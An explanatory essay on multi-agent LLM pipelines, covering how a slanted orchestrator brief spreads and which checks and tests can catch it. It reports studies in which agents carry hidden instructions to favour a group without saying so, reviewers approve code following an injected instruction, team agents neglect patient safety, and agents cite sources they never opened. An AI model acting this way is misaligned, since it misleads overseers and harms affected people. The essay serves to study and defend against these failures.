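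*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) links these echo chambers to confirmation bias, an agent's tendency to follow a suggestion in its prompt. Its method imitates a debate inside a single model by combining differently weighted concepts. The method reduced confirmation bias and matched or beat debates among copies of one model, while using much less computation.

Some debate designs look for conflicts between agents, so the agents are unlikely to debate a framing they all share. In *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026), for example, the agents debate only the steps leading up to their first disagreement. Five subagents that all assume pricing was responsible might argue about which price mattered without questioning that assumption.

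### When a minority can win

A correct minority can sometimes persuade the rest, and Mansuri and colleagues work out when. In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it can see may hide its view and state the majority's answer instead. Three rates matter:

- *c* is the chance that a disagreeing agent hides its view.
- *a* is the chance that an agent that has hidden its view then adopts the majority's answer as its own.
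- γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents from wrong answers to right ones.

When only a few agents are right, their share is multiplied each round by about

*1 − ca + (1 − c)γ*

The *ca* term is the loss from agents that give in, and the last term is the gain from those that speak up. The minority grows if *c* is below γ/(γ + *a*), which is about 0.55 when *a* = 0.5 and γ = 0.6. With these values, a correct minority of 10% grows to 12.7% after one round if agents hide their views 30% of the time (*c* = 0.3), but shrinks to 8.3% if they hide them 70% of the time (*c* = 0.7). *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also predicts a tipping point, beyond which conformity turns the models' initial bias into a collective one.

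In tests with nine models, discussion helped less the further teams rose above their own threshold. Instructions to answer honestly reduced hiding, and instructions to value cohesion increased it. The pattern was clear on three sets of tasks and unclear on a fourth.

Models that reason before answering hid their views less often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily, and switching reasoning off made discussion more useful. They also tended to share the facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right answer.

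In this model, a group can't reach the right answer if no agent starts with it, because there is no minority to grow. But real teams recovered from a wrong first majority more often than the model predicted, and they did so when private clues reached the group.

### When each agent holds part of the evidence

The best argument for debate is that one agent may have information the others lack. Most of the experiments above gave every agent the same question and information, but subagents in a pipeline often read different sources, so one of them can bring in a fact that the brief left out.

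Psychologists have studied this situation since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and the facts that would correct it are spread among group members. Anthropic's hiring and investment test is one such task. A review of the human studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spent much more time on the facts they shared than on those only one member had.

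*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the design into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has a shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by road, but no agent can work that out alone.

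Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised accuracy from 23% to 47% on three of the tasks.

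To find the weak point, the researchers changed how 18 of the tasks ran.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| A "secretary" agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they often didn't share the facts they held. This limited the secretary too, since it could only summarize what the agents had already said. In the exchange method, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent summarized the best evidence and the remaining doubts, then voted. Nobody told the agents that others held different facts.

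*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a similar omission in a card-selection puzzle. When only one member of a group had picked a card at the start, human groups nearly always brought up that card early in the discussion, but groups of models often never mentioned it.

Adding a dissenter is a less reliable fix. On three of the HiddenBench tasks, telling one of the four agents to be adversarial raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. Results from so few tasks may not carry over to others, since Gemini scored 89% on those three tasks without a dissenter and only 17% on the set of 18.

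The models tested on HiddenBench date from 2025. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did much better than other groups in Anthropic's test, so the problem is smaller for at least one newer model. All these tasks also include the right answer among the options from the start. A slanted brief may leave it out, and then the agents need to notice both the missing fact and the missing answer.

### What gets lost in synthesis

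If the reports contain the decisive facts, the orchestrator is in the same position as the single agent that scored 81% on HiddenBench. Unlike a vote, it can also side with a minority.

*PoTRE* (2026) tested synthesis on tasks where at least one agent had the right answer but a wrong answer had more votes. A synthesizer that read the agents' reasoning recovered the right answer in 22% to 41% of these cases, depending on the model and task, while a vote by definition recovers none. More elaborate arbitration can recover more, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports recovery rates of 65% on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems.

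Even so, PoTRE's synthesizer failed in most of these cases. The best evidence on how that happens comes from medicine. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested six designs for teams of AI specialists on medical questions and images, using an auditing agent to check 14,400 cases for ten kinds of failure.

The final step dropped a correct minority view in 5.1% of cases. This figure understates how often a correct minority view is lost when there is one, because the total includes cases where all the agents agreed and cases where the minority was wrong. In one case, a radiology agent correctly reported that the brain's ventricles were enlarged, but the synthesizer went with the two agents that reported them as normal.

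More rounds didn't help. Synthesizers dropped minority views about 4% of the time in the first round and 17% to 19% in the second and third. They also accepted a claim because of the role of the agent that made it in 35% of first-round syntheses and 69% of third-round ones. Part of the increase may be because harder cases are more likely to need a third round. The auditor was also stricter than human experts and raised 48 false alarms in a check of 400 cases.

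Zhu and colleagues found that a unanimous answer can also hide a disagreement. Three specialists chose the same option using contradictory rules for staging cancer, and the agent combining their views described this as a difference in terminology. In the sign-ups case, one subagent might blame pricing because fewer people visited the pricing page, and another because more people visited it but then left. An orchestrator that only compares conclusions would count these reports as agreeing.

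A majority can also pull a synthesizer away from its own view. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a moderator had to choose a repair plan. Software engineers had correctly found a bug, but a larger group of analysts preferred another plan. The moderator could drift towards the analysts' position even when it had strongly opposed it at first.

Counts alone may cause this. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found that a model gave more weight to facts held by more members when tags showed who held each fact. An orchestrator that labels the steady payments "reported by one subagent of five" may therefore make them seem less important, even though only one subagent had the payment records.

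The way a synthesizer combines reports matters as well. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), picking the best of several outputs beat blending them by almost four standard deviations. The paper's explanation is that a diverse team is valuable because one of its outputs may be excellent, and blending averages that output with the rest. The blending was a single pass by a Claude Sonnet model, so a better synthesizer might narrow the gap. But when the reports contain different facts rather than finished answers, picking one loses the facts found only in the others. In the emergency task, an orchestrator that picked the best single report would know about the river but not the dam.

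A confident explanation for a choice isn't a reliable sign that the choice is good. In one transcript in *The Interaction Tax* (2026), a synthesizer picked the highest-scoring of three solutions to a mathematical problem but justified it with false mathematics. The solution was also trivial, and the same model produced it on every run.

Synthesis has a weakness specific to framing, because the orchestrator that combines the reports usually wrote the briefs too. If it judges the reports by how well they answer the question about pricing, a report that questions the premise looks like a poor answer.

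### The sign-ups case as a hidden profile

Suppose all five subagents have data showing that recorded sign-ups fell in the month the prices changed, and that this makes the price change four times as likely as a broken counter to be the cause. Only one subagent has the payment records, which show that the number of new payers stayed the same. Only one other has the changes to the website's code, which show that an update in March altered the counter. Suppose also that each of these two findings is three times as likely if the counter is broken as if the price change caused the fall, and that they are independent given the cause.

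Each of the two subagents with one private fact still favours pricing, by 4 to 3. The three subagents with neither fact favour it by 4 to 1. All five therefore vote for pricing, although the facts together favour the counter by 9 to 4. No subagent has made a mistake, but a vote cannot combine the two facts.

Debate makes this worse if the subagents exchange only conclusions, because the two with the clues see four others blaming pricing. It can work if they exchange facts, since any subagent that learns about both the steady payments and the changed counter should change its answer, as long as the question allows the counter as an answer.

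For a synthesis to work, the reports must include the same two facts, and the orchestrator must look for a cause that fits all the figures. If the orchestrator starts from the five matching conclusions, it can easily blame the prices and mention the steady payments only as a curiosity.

All three methods fail if the orchestrator divided the work by features of the new pricing, so that nobody read the payment records or the code. But debate could still help if the agents have different tools and can use them between rounds. A subagent that reads about the steady payments could decide to open the website's code, although no brief mentioned it. Experiments on debate in front of a judge give some indirect support. Kenton and colleagues (2024), whose work Qian summarizes, found that debate beat asking the judge directly when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. Without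 that difference in information, the results were mixed. *Elenchus* (2026) describes a similar result by Khan and colleagues (2024).

An orchestrator can get much of this benefit without an open debate by sending the subagents a second brief with the facts but not the conclusions, and asking each one what in its own sources might explain those facts. It should vote only on narrow questions that several subagents have answered from the same evidence, such as whether a page of the records shows 600 payments or 800. For the cause of the fall, the follow-up message could read:

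> The website counter shows 3,000 sign-ups in February and 2,000 in March. The payment records show 600 new customers in each month. What in your sources could explain both? If you have a tool that could settle it, use it, and report what you find before you say what you think the cause is.

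## Adding independent checks

The orchestrator that wrote the original briefs also sends the follow-up message about the two sets of counts, and it may never send that message if it has already settled on pricing. An independent check is a judgement made without seeing the brief, reasoning or conclusion it is meant to test, so it doesn't depend on the orchestrator having doubts.

Many checks fall short of this. For example, a checker that gets only the draft answer and the five reports on pricing can do little more than confirm that they agree.

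### What makes a check independent

How much a check adds depends on what the checker has seen, which model it runs on, what evidence it can open and whether it can send work back.

Even a short label can sway a checker. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues told models that an earlier automated analysis had marked a piece of code as safe or vulnerable. Such cues shifted the verdicts of all eight models, mainly by changing how readily they flagged code as vulnerable, not how well they distinguished safe code from vulnerable code. In another study the paper describes, hiding unverifiable comments from the checker worked better than telling it to distrust them. A third found that misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models, so the problem may be smaller for some checkers. Withholding the orchestrator's theory is still safer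 than warning the checker about it.

A checker also needs evidence that the other agents didn't write. If it reads only their reports, it can find contradictions between them but not a payment count that every report left out. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that runs tests and inspects files instead of relying on an agent's account of its work. It records any check that failed or couldn't run as "not verified". Anthropic similarly uses one agent to write web pages and another to evaluate them. According to InfoQ (2026), the evaluator opens the live page in a browser and tries it out before writing its critique.

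Finally, the pipeline has to act on what the checker finds. In the experiments with claim tracking and rollback, detecting an error hardly helped unless the software could also block the message or send it back.

These conditions can conflict, because a checker with no context can't determine what to test. One way to handle this is to have the checker work first from the user's request and the records, much like the extra subagent that never sees the brief. The pipeline then shows it the draft and prompts it to explain any difference.

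### A slant planted in chosen agents

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a slant in chosen agents and measured how much of it reached the final answer. The agents predicted whether school students would fail a course. One public dataset covered 395 students of mathematics and the other 649 students of Portuguese. Wu and colleagues compared three pipelines:

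- a prediction agent working alone
- an explanation agent that summarizes patterns in the data, followed by a prediction agent that reads the summary
- the same two agents, plus a statistical model trained on other students' records and a judge agent

In the third pipeline, the system keeps the statistical model's prediction if the model and the prediction agent agree about whether a student will fail. If they disagree, the judge decides after reading the student's record, the explanation and both predictions.

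Wu and colleagues created the slant by telling chosen agents to favour female students in borderline cases, or male students in other runs, and never to mention it. The statistical model received no such instruction. Each run used one of five language models for all its agents: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3.6 Plus.

Their measure, Favor Bias Strength (FBS), compares each slanted run with a clean run of the same pipeline:

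*FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o)*

Here *b* is the share of a group that the clean run predicts will fail, and *r* is the share that the slanted run predicts will fail. The subscript *f* marks the favoured group and *o* the other group. Suppose the clean run predicts failure for 30% of each group, and the slanted run predicts it for 22% of the women and 33% of the men. Then FBS = 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11. Zero means the slant had no net effect. Subtracting the clean run removes differences between the groups that were present without the slant. FBS doesn't measure whether the predictions became less accurate.

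The table shows FBS averaged over the five models, for the mathematics data and a slant towards women.

| Slanted agents | Without the statistical model and judge | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.205 | 0.054 |
| Explanation | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| Explanation and prediction | 0.225 | 0.087 |
| Explanation, prediction and judge | Not applicable | 0.157 |

When only the prediction agent had the slant, the check cut the slant's effect by 74%. In the other three combinations of dataset and direction, it cut the effect by between 63% and 94%.

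The row with only the explanation agent slanted is the closest to a slanted brief, because that agent influences the prediction only through the text it passes on. The effect was 0.228 for Gemini 3 and 0.145 for Qwen, but small enough to be chance for the other three models. On the Portuguese data, the average was close to zero in both directions. An instruction to favour a group in borderline cases apparently has much less effect when it reaches another agent only through a general summary. A brief can do more damage because it can pose a question that excludes the right answer.

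The check removed only about 31% of the explanation agent's effect, and that figure is rough because the individual scores have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.07. The reduction was probably small because the judge, which is supposed to correct for the slanted explanation, also reads it. The statistical model is the only part of the check that does not take the explanation as input.

### Whether several slants multiply

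The check reduced FBS much less when all three agents had the slant. FBS averaged 0.157, 30% below the 0.225 for two slanted agents with no check. With an unslanted judge, the reduction was 61%.

Wu and colleagues also claim that the combined effect of slants in several agents is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The table compares the two for the mathematics data with a slant towards women, in the pipeline with the judge.

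| Model | Sum of the three separate effects | All three agents slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The claim holds for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 but fails for the other three models. The difference for GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance, so only the result for Gemini 3 clearly supports the claim. On the Portuguese data, the joint effect was larger for three of the five models, but never by more than 0.06.

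Gemini's result shows how a check can fail. The judge rules only on disagreements, so slanting it alone had almost no effect (0.008). Slanting only the other two agents created more disagreements, but the unslanted judge settled many of them against the slant, and FBS reached only 0.141. Slanting all three sent those disagreements to a judge with the same slant, and FBS rose to 0.366. An orchestrator that writes the subagents' briefs and then the checker's instructions can cause the same failure by slanting both the same way.

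The statistical model needs past cases with known outcomes, which a one-off question about sign-ups doesn't have. Ordinary code can sometimes provide a similar check. A rule that compares new customers with recorded sign-ups each month would find that the ratio jumped from 20% in February to 30% in March, and could flag the jump as needing an explanation. The framing in a brief can't affect this check, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

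### Reviewing in a fresh context

The simplest check is to have the same model review the work in a new context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can matter. Models in the study rated the same work both as text from the user in a new context and as their own earlier output in the conversation.

In one test, the models wrote fixes for software faults and then rated them. When they rated the fixes in a fresh context, a randomly chosen working fix outscored a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the fix was in the model's previous message and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same message. The models mostly became more generous to faulty fixes. In another test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Giving the models more room to reason didn't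 consistently help.

Telling a model that it wrote the work had little effect on the bias, which came mainly from the work's position in the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually just written it. A pipeline therefore has to start a new context for the review, because telling an agent to review its own draft as if a stranger had written it would help little.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a much smaller benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table shows F1, a score that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors.

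| What the reviewer had seen | F1 |
|---|---|
| The work only, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole session and its own first review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the first and last rows is clearly larger than chance. Song left out one of the three runs of same-session review because its records might not be raw model output. Including that run would have made the fresh reviewer's lead over each of the others significant.

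The two studies' results may differ because Song planted the errors, so the model had no earlier reasoning in favour of them, whereas the models in the study by Khullar and colleagues were judging their own mistakes. An orchestrator's framing is more like one of its own mistakes than a planted error, which favours checking it in a fresh context.

Song's fresh reviewer found 48% of the factual errors, but only 19% of the missing functions and 13% of the places where the work didn't suit its setting. The two lower rates are more relevant here because a framing usually hides omissions.

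Letting the reviewer talk to the author doesn't seem to help. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a fresh reviewer asked the author follow-up questions and then reviewed the work again. It found more of the errors but raised so many false alarms that F1 fell by 7.3 percentage points.

Seeing the author's reasoning carries a similar risk. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that fluent reasoning easily persuaded weak judges to accept wrong answers. Strong judges were more selective, but well-written, misleading reasoning still fooled them. A reviewer of the sign-ups answer should therefore see the counts before reading any argument that the new prices didn't deter serious buyers.

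It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the original request. Song's fresh reviewer scored lower when it saw the request, though the difference could be chance. But a reviewer that doesn't know what the user asked can't tell whether the orchestrator changed the question. To check framing, the reviewer needs the user's own words and should not see the orchestrator's brief.

### Reviewing with a different model

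*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covered 37 models. Models solved problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and other models judged the answers. The study measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

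Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. It helped less when the two models' answers were more similar. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added OpenAI and Google models as reviewers to the earlier experiment. One fresh review by Claude and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The advantage may come partly from the second reviewer's ability, because the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a cheap second model may add little even if it differs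 greatly from the first.

Different models also share blind spots, as the earlier studies of correlated errors found. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested every pairing of three models as code author and reviewer, and the teams still amplified particular security flaws. On hiring panels where every evaluator ran on a different model, one adversarial agent's bias still spread to the others.

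### Whether mixed models spread preferences more

*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) reports that preferences fade among agents that share a model but spread through a network of different models. If this were true, adding a second model could make a pipeline's checks worse.

The agents in this experiment choose among five answering styles, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. In each round, an agent writes two answers in different styles and another agent picks the better one. The winning style gains 8% in weight, which makes the agent more likely to use it again, and the losing style drops 4%. After 20 rounds, Liu measures how far the agent's weights have moved and treats this as the strength of the link from the evaluator.

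Liu then calculates each network's spectral radius, the measure of feedback introduced in the section on topology. It was 1.391 for three copies of DeepSeek and 1.296 for a mix of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so by this measure the mixed network spread preferences slightly less.

Liu reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing identical agents in a chain, where influence fades from one agent to the next, with mixed agents in a different layout, where they all evaluate one another. When the identical agents all evaluated one another, their preferences spread too. Liu also cites much stronger links, of 0.85 to 1.3, between GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but these come from an earlier experiment, *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* (2026). In a typical run of the new experiment, the links between the same two models were only 0.13 and 0.19.

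A radius above 1 also doesn't show that preferences snowball. Liu's table sets every agent's influence on itself to 1, so the radius exceeds 1 whenever all the agents have any influence on each other. Without those entries, the radii are 0.391 and 0.296.

The links in the mixed network may not measure influence. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the average link was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for the real models. Liu replies that the coin-flip network has a radius of only 1.19. But six roughly equal links averaging 0.169 would give a radius of about 1.34, higher than the mixed network's 1.296.

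Liu's proposed remedy has the same weakness. Replacing one evaluator with a majority vote of three cut the measured influence by 69%. In the one run with published details, it fell to 0.073, below the figure for coin flips. A majority vote of three coin flips is as random as a single flip, so averaging alone can't explain a figure that low, and chance may account for part of the drop.

The paper therefore gives no reason to avoid mixing models, but it also doesn't show that mixing protects a pipeline. A preference for step-by-step answers is also fairly different from an assumption about what caused a problem.

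### Why agents in teams check less

A pipeline of capable agents may still have none that checks the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people who see a problem leave it to others who could also act.

In their main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. The agents couldn't meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one they sacrificed.

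In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program. In others, a project manager split it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The coders couldn't message each other, so the team worked much like an orchestrator with eight subagents. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

The share of sepsis cases that the teams caught fell by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap here and the smallest on a second task, so a builder can't predict a team's behaviour from how well the model does alone.

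Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find where the checking failed. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Agents that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. Some said that another agent should deal with the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some said nothing. Each coder was following its brief, which was to finish one module.

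They then tried several changes to the team. For each change, the table shows the estimated gain in the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Set-up | Gain (points) | Explained by testing, finding and fixing |
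|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed it to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with every coder. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own modules, which would explain why it worked well with a lead.

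Group chat added 54 points with Mythos Preview but took away 3 with Opus 4.6. Reviews didn't reliably help either, whether the reviewer was a dedicated agent, a fellow coder or the manager, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder responsible for safety also failed, as did telling coders to pass their concerns to the manager. Only the lead had both sole responsibility for the whole program and the power to change it.

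The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the gains because Srinivasan and colleagues controlled which team did the work but not which agents chose to test it. Something else could have caused both the testing and the better results.

The results were less clear on the second task, a program that recommends news articles without promoting misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was 3 to 17 points, and testing, finding and fixing explained only 16% of it. Adding only a lead gained less than 2 points, adding only a document gained about 5, and adding both gained between 8 and 9. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects. An ethics lead with authority over the team brought Opus 4.1's proposals above the single agent's ethical standard, though most other models had smaller gaps to close.

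The two programming tasks stated the goal that the team neglected, and a safety lead can measure a program against a 95% target. In the sign-ups case, nobody has told the agents that the question might be wrong. A lead responsible for checking the question would need an explicit job, such as confirming from a second source that what the agents were asked to explain happened. None of these experiments tests such a role.

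A shared document is also risky when the orchestrator writes it. If the orchestrator writes that the team is looking for the fault in the new pricing, every subagent reads that framing twice. It would be safer for the document to list what any answer has to show, without naming a cause.

### Comparing the checks

The table compares the options for a pipeline like the one in the sign-ups case. The column on framings is mostly inference, because these studies tested planted errors, group bias and neglected goals rather than slanted questions.

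| Check | Extra cost | Framing it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in ordinary code | Almost nothing per run, but somebody has to write it | A premise that conflicts with a known relation between figures | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
| A statistical model, with a judge for disagreements | Past cases with known outcomes, and a call to the judge for some cases | A slant in how agents treat many similar cases | A slant that the judge shares, or a one-off question |
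| A fresh reviewer that reads only the draft | One short call | An unsupported assumption visible in the answer | A cause that the draft never mentions |
| A fresh reviewer with the user's words and the records | Reading the records again | A category or cause that the orchestrator added | An assumption in the user's question |
| A reviewer on a different model | One call to a model about as capable as the first | An assumption that the first model tends to accept | Blind spots that both models share |
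| A lead with authority over the whole answer | One agent's work throughout the job | A gap between the parts of the work | Whatever its own instructions leave out |

Repairing a damaged report restores a restriction that somebody had already found, so it is not on the list. Debate is a poor substitute for any of these checks if all the agents start from the same brief.

For the sign-ups question, the rule that compares sign-ups with payments is worth having if the company already tracks both figures. The next best use of tokens is a fresh reviewer that is given the user's question, the payment records and the counter's totals. It should run on a different model if an equally capable one is available. A reviewer that sees only the draft uses fewer tokens, but the draft is where the payment counts are most likely to be missing.

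The pipeline should fix the reviewer's instructions in advance so that the orchestrator can't add its theory to them. They could require the reviewer to confirm the event from a second record before explaining it, and to return the draft if it can't do so. The same instructions would work for a fall in sales or a rise in complaints. They would also give the reviewer a reason to question the user's premise that sign-ups fell, which the other checks mostly don't test.

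## Testing a pipeline and tracing a bad answer

Before users rely on a pipeline's answers, its builder can test its checks by deliberately giving it a slanted brief. If the final answers stay the same, either the subagents ignored the slant or something later in the pipeline corrected it. If the answers change, the builder learns how much damage such a slant can do.

### A test with paired briefs

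The test needs tasks with known answers, such as past incidents whose cause was later established. For each task, the builder writes two briefs with the same facts and about the same length, one with a neutral question and one with a question that presumes a cause. In the sign-ups case, the neutral question could be why recorded sign-ups fell in March, and the slanted one could be which part of the new pricing made them fall.

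Everything else stays fixed, including the user's request, the number of subagents, the models, their settings and their tools. The subagents should search saved copies of pages and records, because live search results can change between runs.

Inserting the briefs directly is best, because an orchestrator would reword them and the two versions would then differ in more than their slant. The test therefore measures how the pipeline handles a slanted brief, not how often its orchestrator writes one. To measure how often that happens, the builder can collect briefs from ordinary runs and ask someone who has seen only the user's request to mark every cause or category the orchestrator added.

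Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder runs 100 tasks once with each brief, and the slanted brief always presumes that pricing is the cause. The final answer names pricing in 18 of the neutral runs and 41 of the slanted ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. If the two sets of runs were separate samples, the standard error of that difference would be

*√(0.18 × 0.82/100 + 0.41 × 0.59/100) ≈ 0.062*

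A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 11 to 35 points. The slant clearly changes the answers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 tasks.

Since both sets contain the same tasks, the builder can also count the tasks whose answer changed. Suppose 28 switched to pricing under the slanted brief and 5 switched away from it. The difference is still 23 points, but the interval narrows to about 13 to 33. The five switches in the unexpected direction are probably chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Running the neutral brief twice shows how much switching to expect without any slant. (Favor Bias Strength, the measure from the experiment with planted slants, subtracts a clean run for a similar reason.)

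Running one task 100 times would also give a narrow interval, but only for that task. The builder should vary the presumed cause too, since a pipeline that resists a bad theory about pricing may still accept one about the weather. The results go out of date. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls for re-testing any agent after a software update, because a new model version can change how the whole system behaves.

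### Why accuracy can miss a slant

Suppose that pricing really was the cause in 20 of the 100 tasks. The results could then look like this:

| | Neutral brief | Slanted brief |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that name pricing | 18 | 41 |
| Correct answers, pricing was the cause (20 tasks) | 12 | 20 |
| Correct answers, something else was the cause (80 tasks) | 48 | 40 |
| Correct answers in total | 60 | 60 |

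The slanted brief made the pipeline name pricing more than twice as often. Accuracy was still 60% with either brief, because the pipeline gained eight correct answers where pricing was the cause and lost eight where it wasn't. A builder who looked only at accuracy would therefore think the slant was harmless. If pricing were the cause less often in real use than in the test, the slanted brief would lower accuracy.

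A pipeline can also reach a correct final answer despite a damaged handoff, so the builder should record the intermediate steps, including the range of sources the subagents opened and causes they investigated. Tool logs are better evidence of this than the subagents' reports, because agents sometimes cite documents they never opened. If the subagents checked an average of four causes under the neutral brief and fewer than two under the slanted one, the slant narrowed the search even in runs that reached the correct answer.

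Another measure is how often subagents challenged the brief and what the orchestrator did in response. If subagents objected in 12 of the 100 slanted runs and the orchestrator acted on 3 of those objections, the pipeline has two faults, because subagents didn't challenge most of the slanted briefs and the orchestrator failed to act on most of the objections it received. The builder also needs to count objections in the neutral runs, since a subagent that objects to everything would score well on the slanted ones.

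Comparing the reports with the final answers shows where the slant strengthens or weakens. If 60% of the reports in the slanted runs name pricing but only 41% of the final answers do, the synthesis is removing some of the slant.

Ordinary error monitoring can't replace these methods. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, wrong runs often finished without an error signal.

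### What the logs need to hold

After a real failure there is no second brief to compare with, so the builder has to work from the logs. For each call to a model, they should hold:

- the full text in the agent's context, including anything the software added automatically
- the output, the model's version and its settings
- every tool call and a saved copy of the result, including pages that failed to load
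- for a summary, the text that it replaced
- an identifier for each brief and report, and a link from each claim in the final answer to the reports behind it

The last item is a record of where each claim came from and which agents have handled it. The pipeline's code should assign each claim an identifier, because an agent that rewrites a claim may also drop or change its identifier.

The full context matters because a builder can be wrong about what a subagent received. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes assuming that Claude Code subagents would follow the "skills" (files of guidance on matters such as coding style) active in the main session. In fact, a subagent gets these skills only if the orchestrator passes them on. A builder could see whether that happened from the subagent's logged context, but not from a diagram of the pipeline.

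### Walking back from the answer

In the sign-ups case, the builder starts with the sentence in the final answer that blames the new prices.

1. The links from that sentence lead to four reports that name pricing and a fifth that says the new prices didn't deter serious buyers.
2. Searching the logs for the first mention of pricing as a cause leads past the reports to the orchestrator's briefs. The subagents didn't reach this theory independently.
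3. The user's request doesn't mention pricing, so the orchestrator added it. The request does assume that sign-ups fell, which the builder should also check.
4. The builder then looks for evidence that could have corrected the answer. The tool results of the subagent with the payment records contain 600 first payments in each month, but its report contains only percentages.
5. Finally, the builder lists the sources that no subagent opened. These include the website's code, where the faulty update was.

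The last step is necessary because searching the logs for the counter finds nothing if every subagent studied an aspect of pricing.

This trace turns up two possible causes, the brief and the report that left out the counts. To find out which mattered, the builder can change one at a time, keep everything before the change and rerun everything after it. The builder also needs to replay the original run several times without changes, since its answer may have been a fluke.

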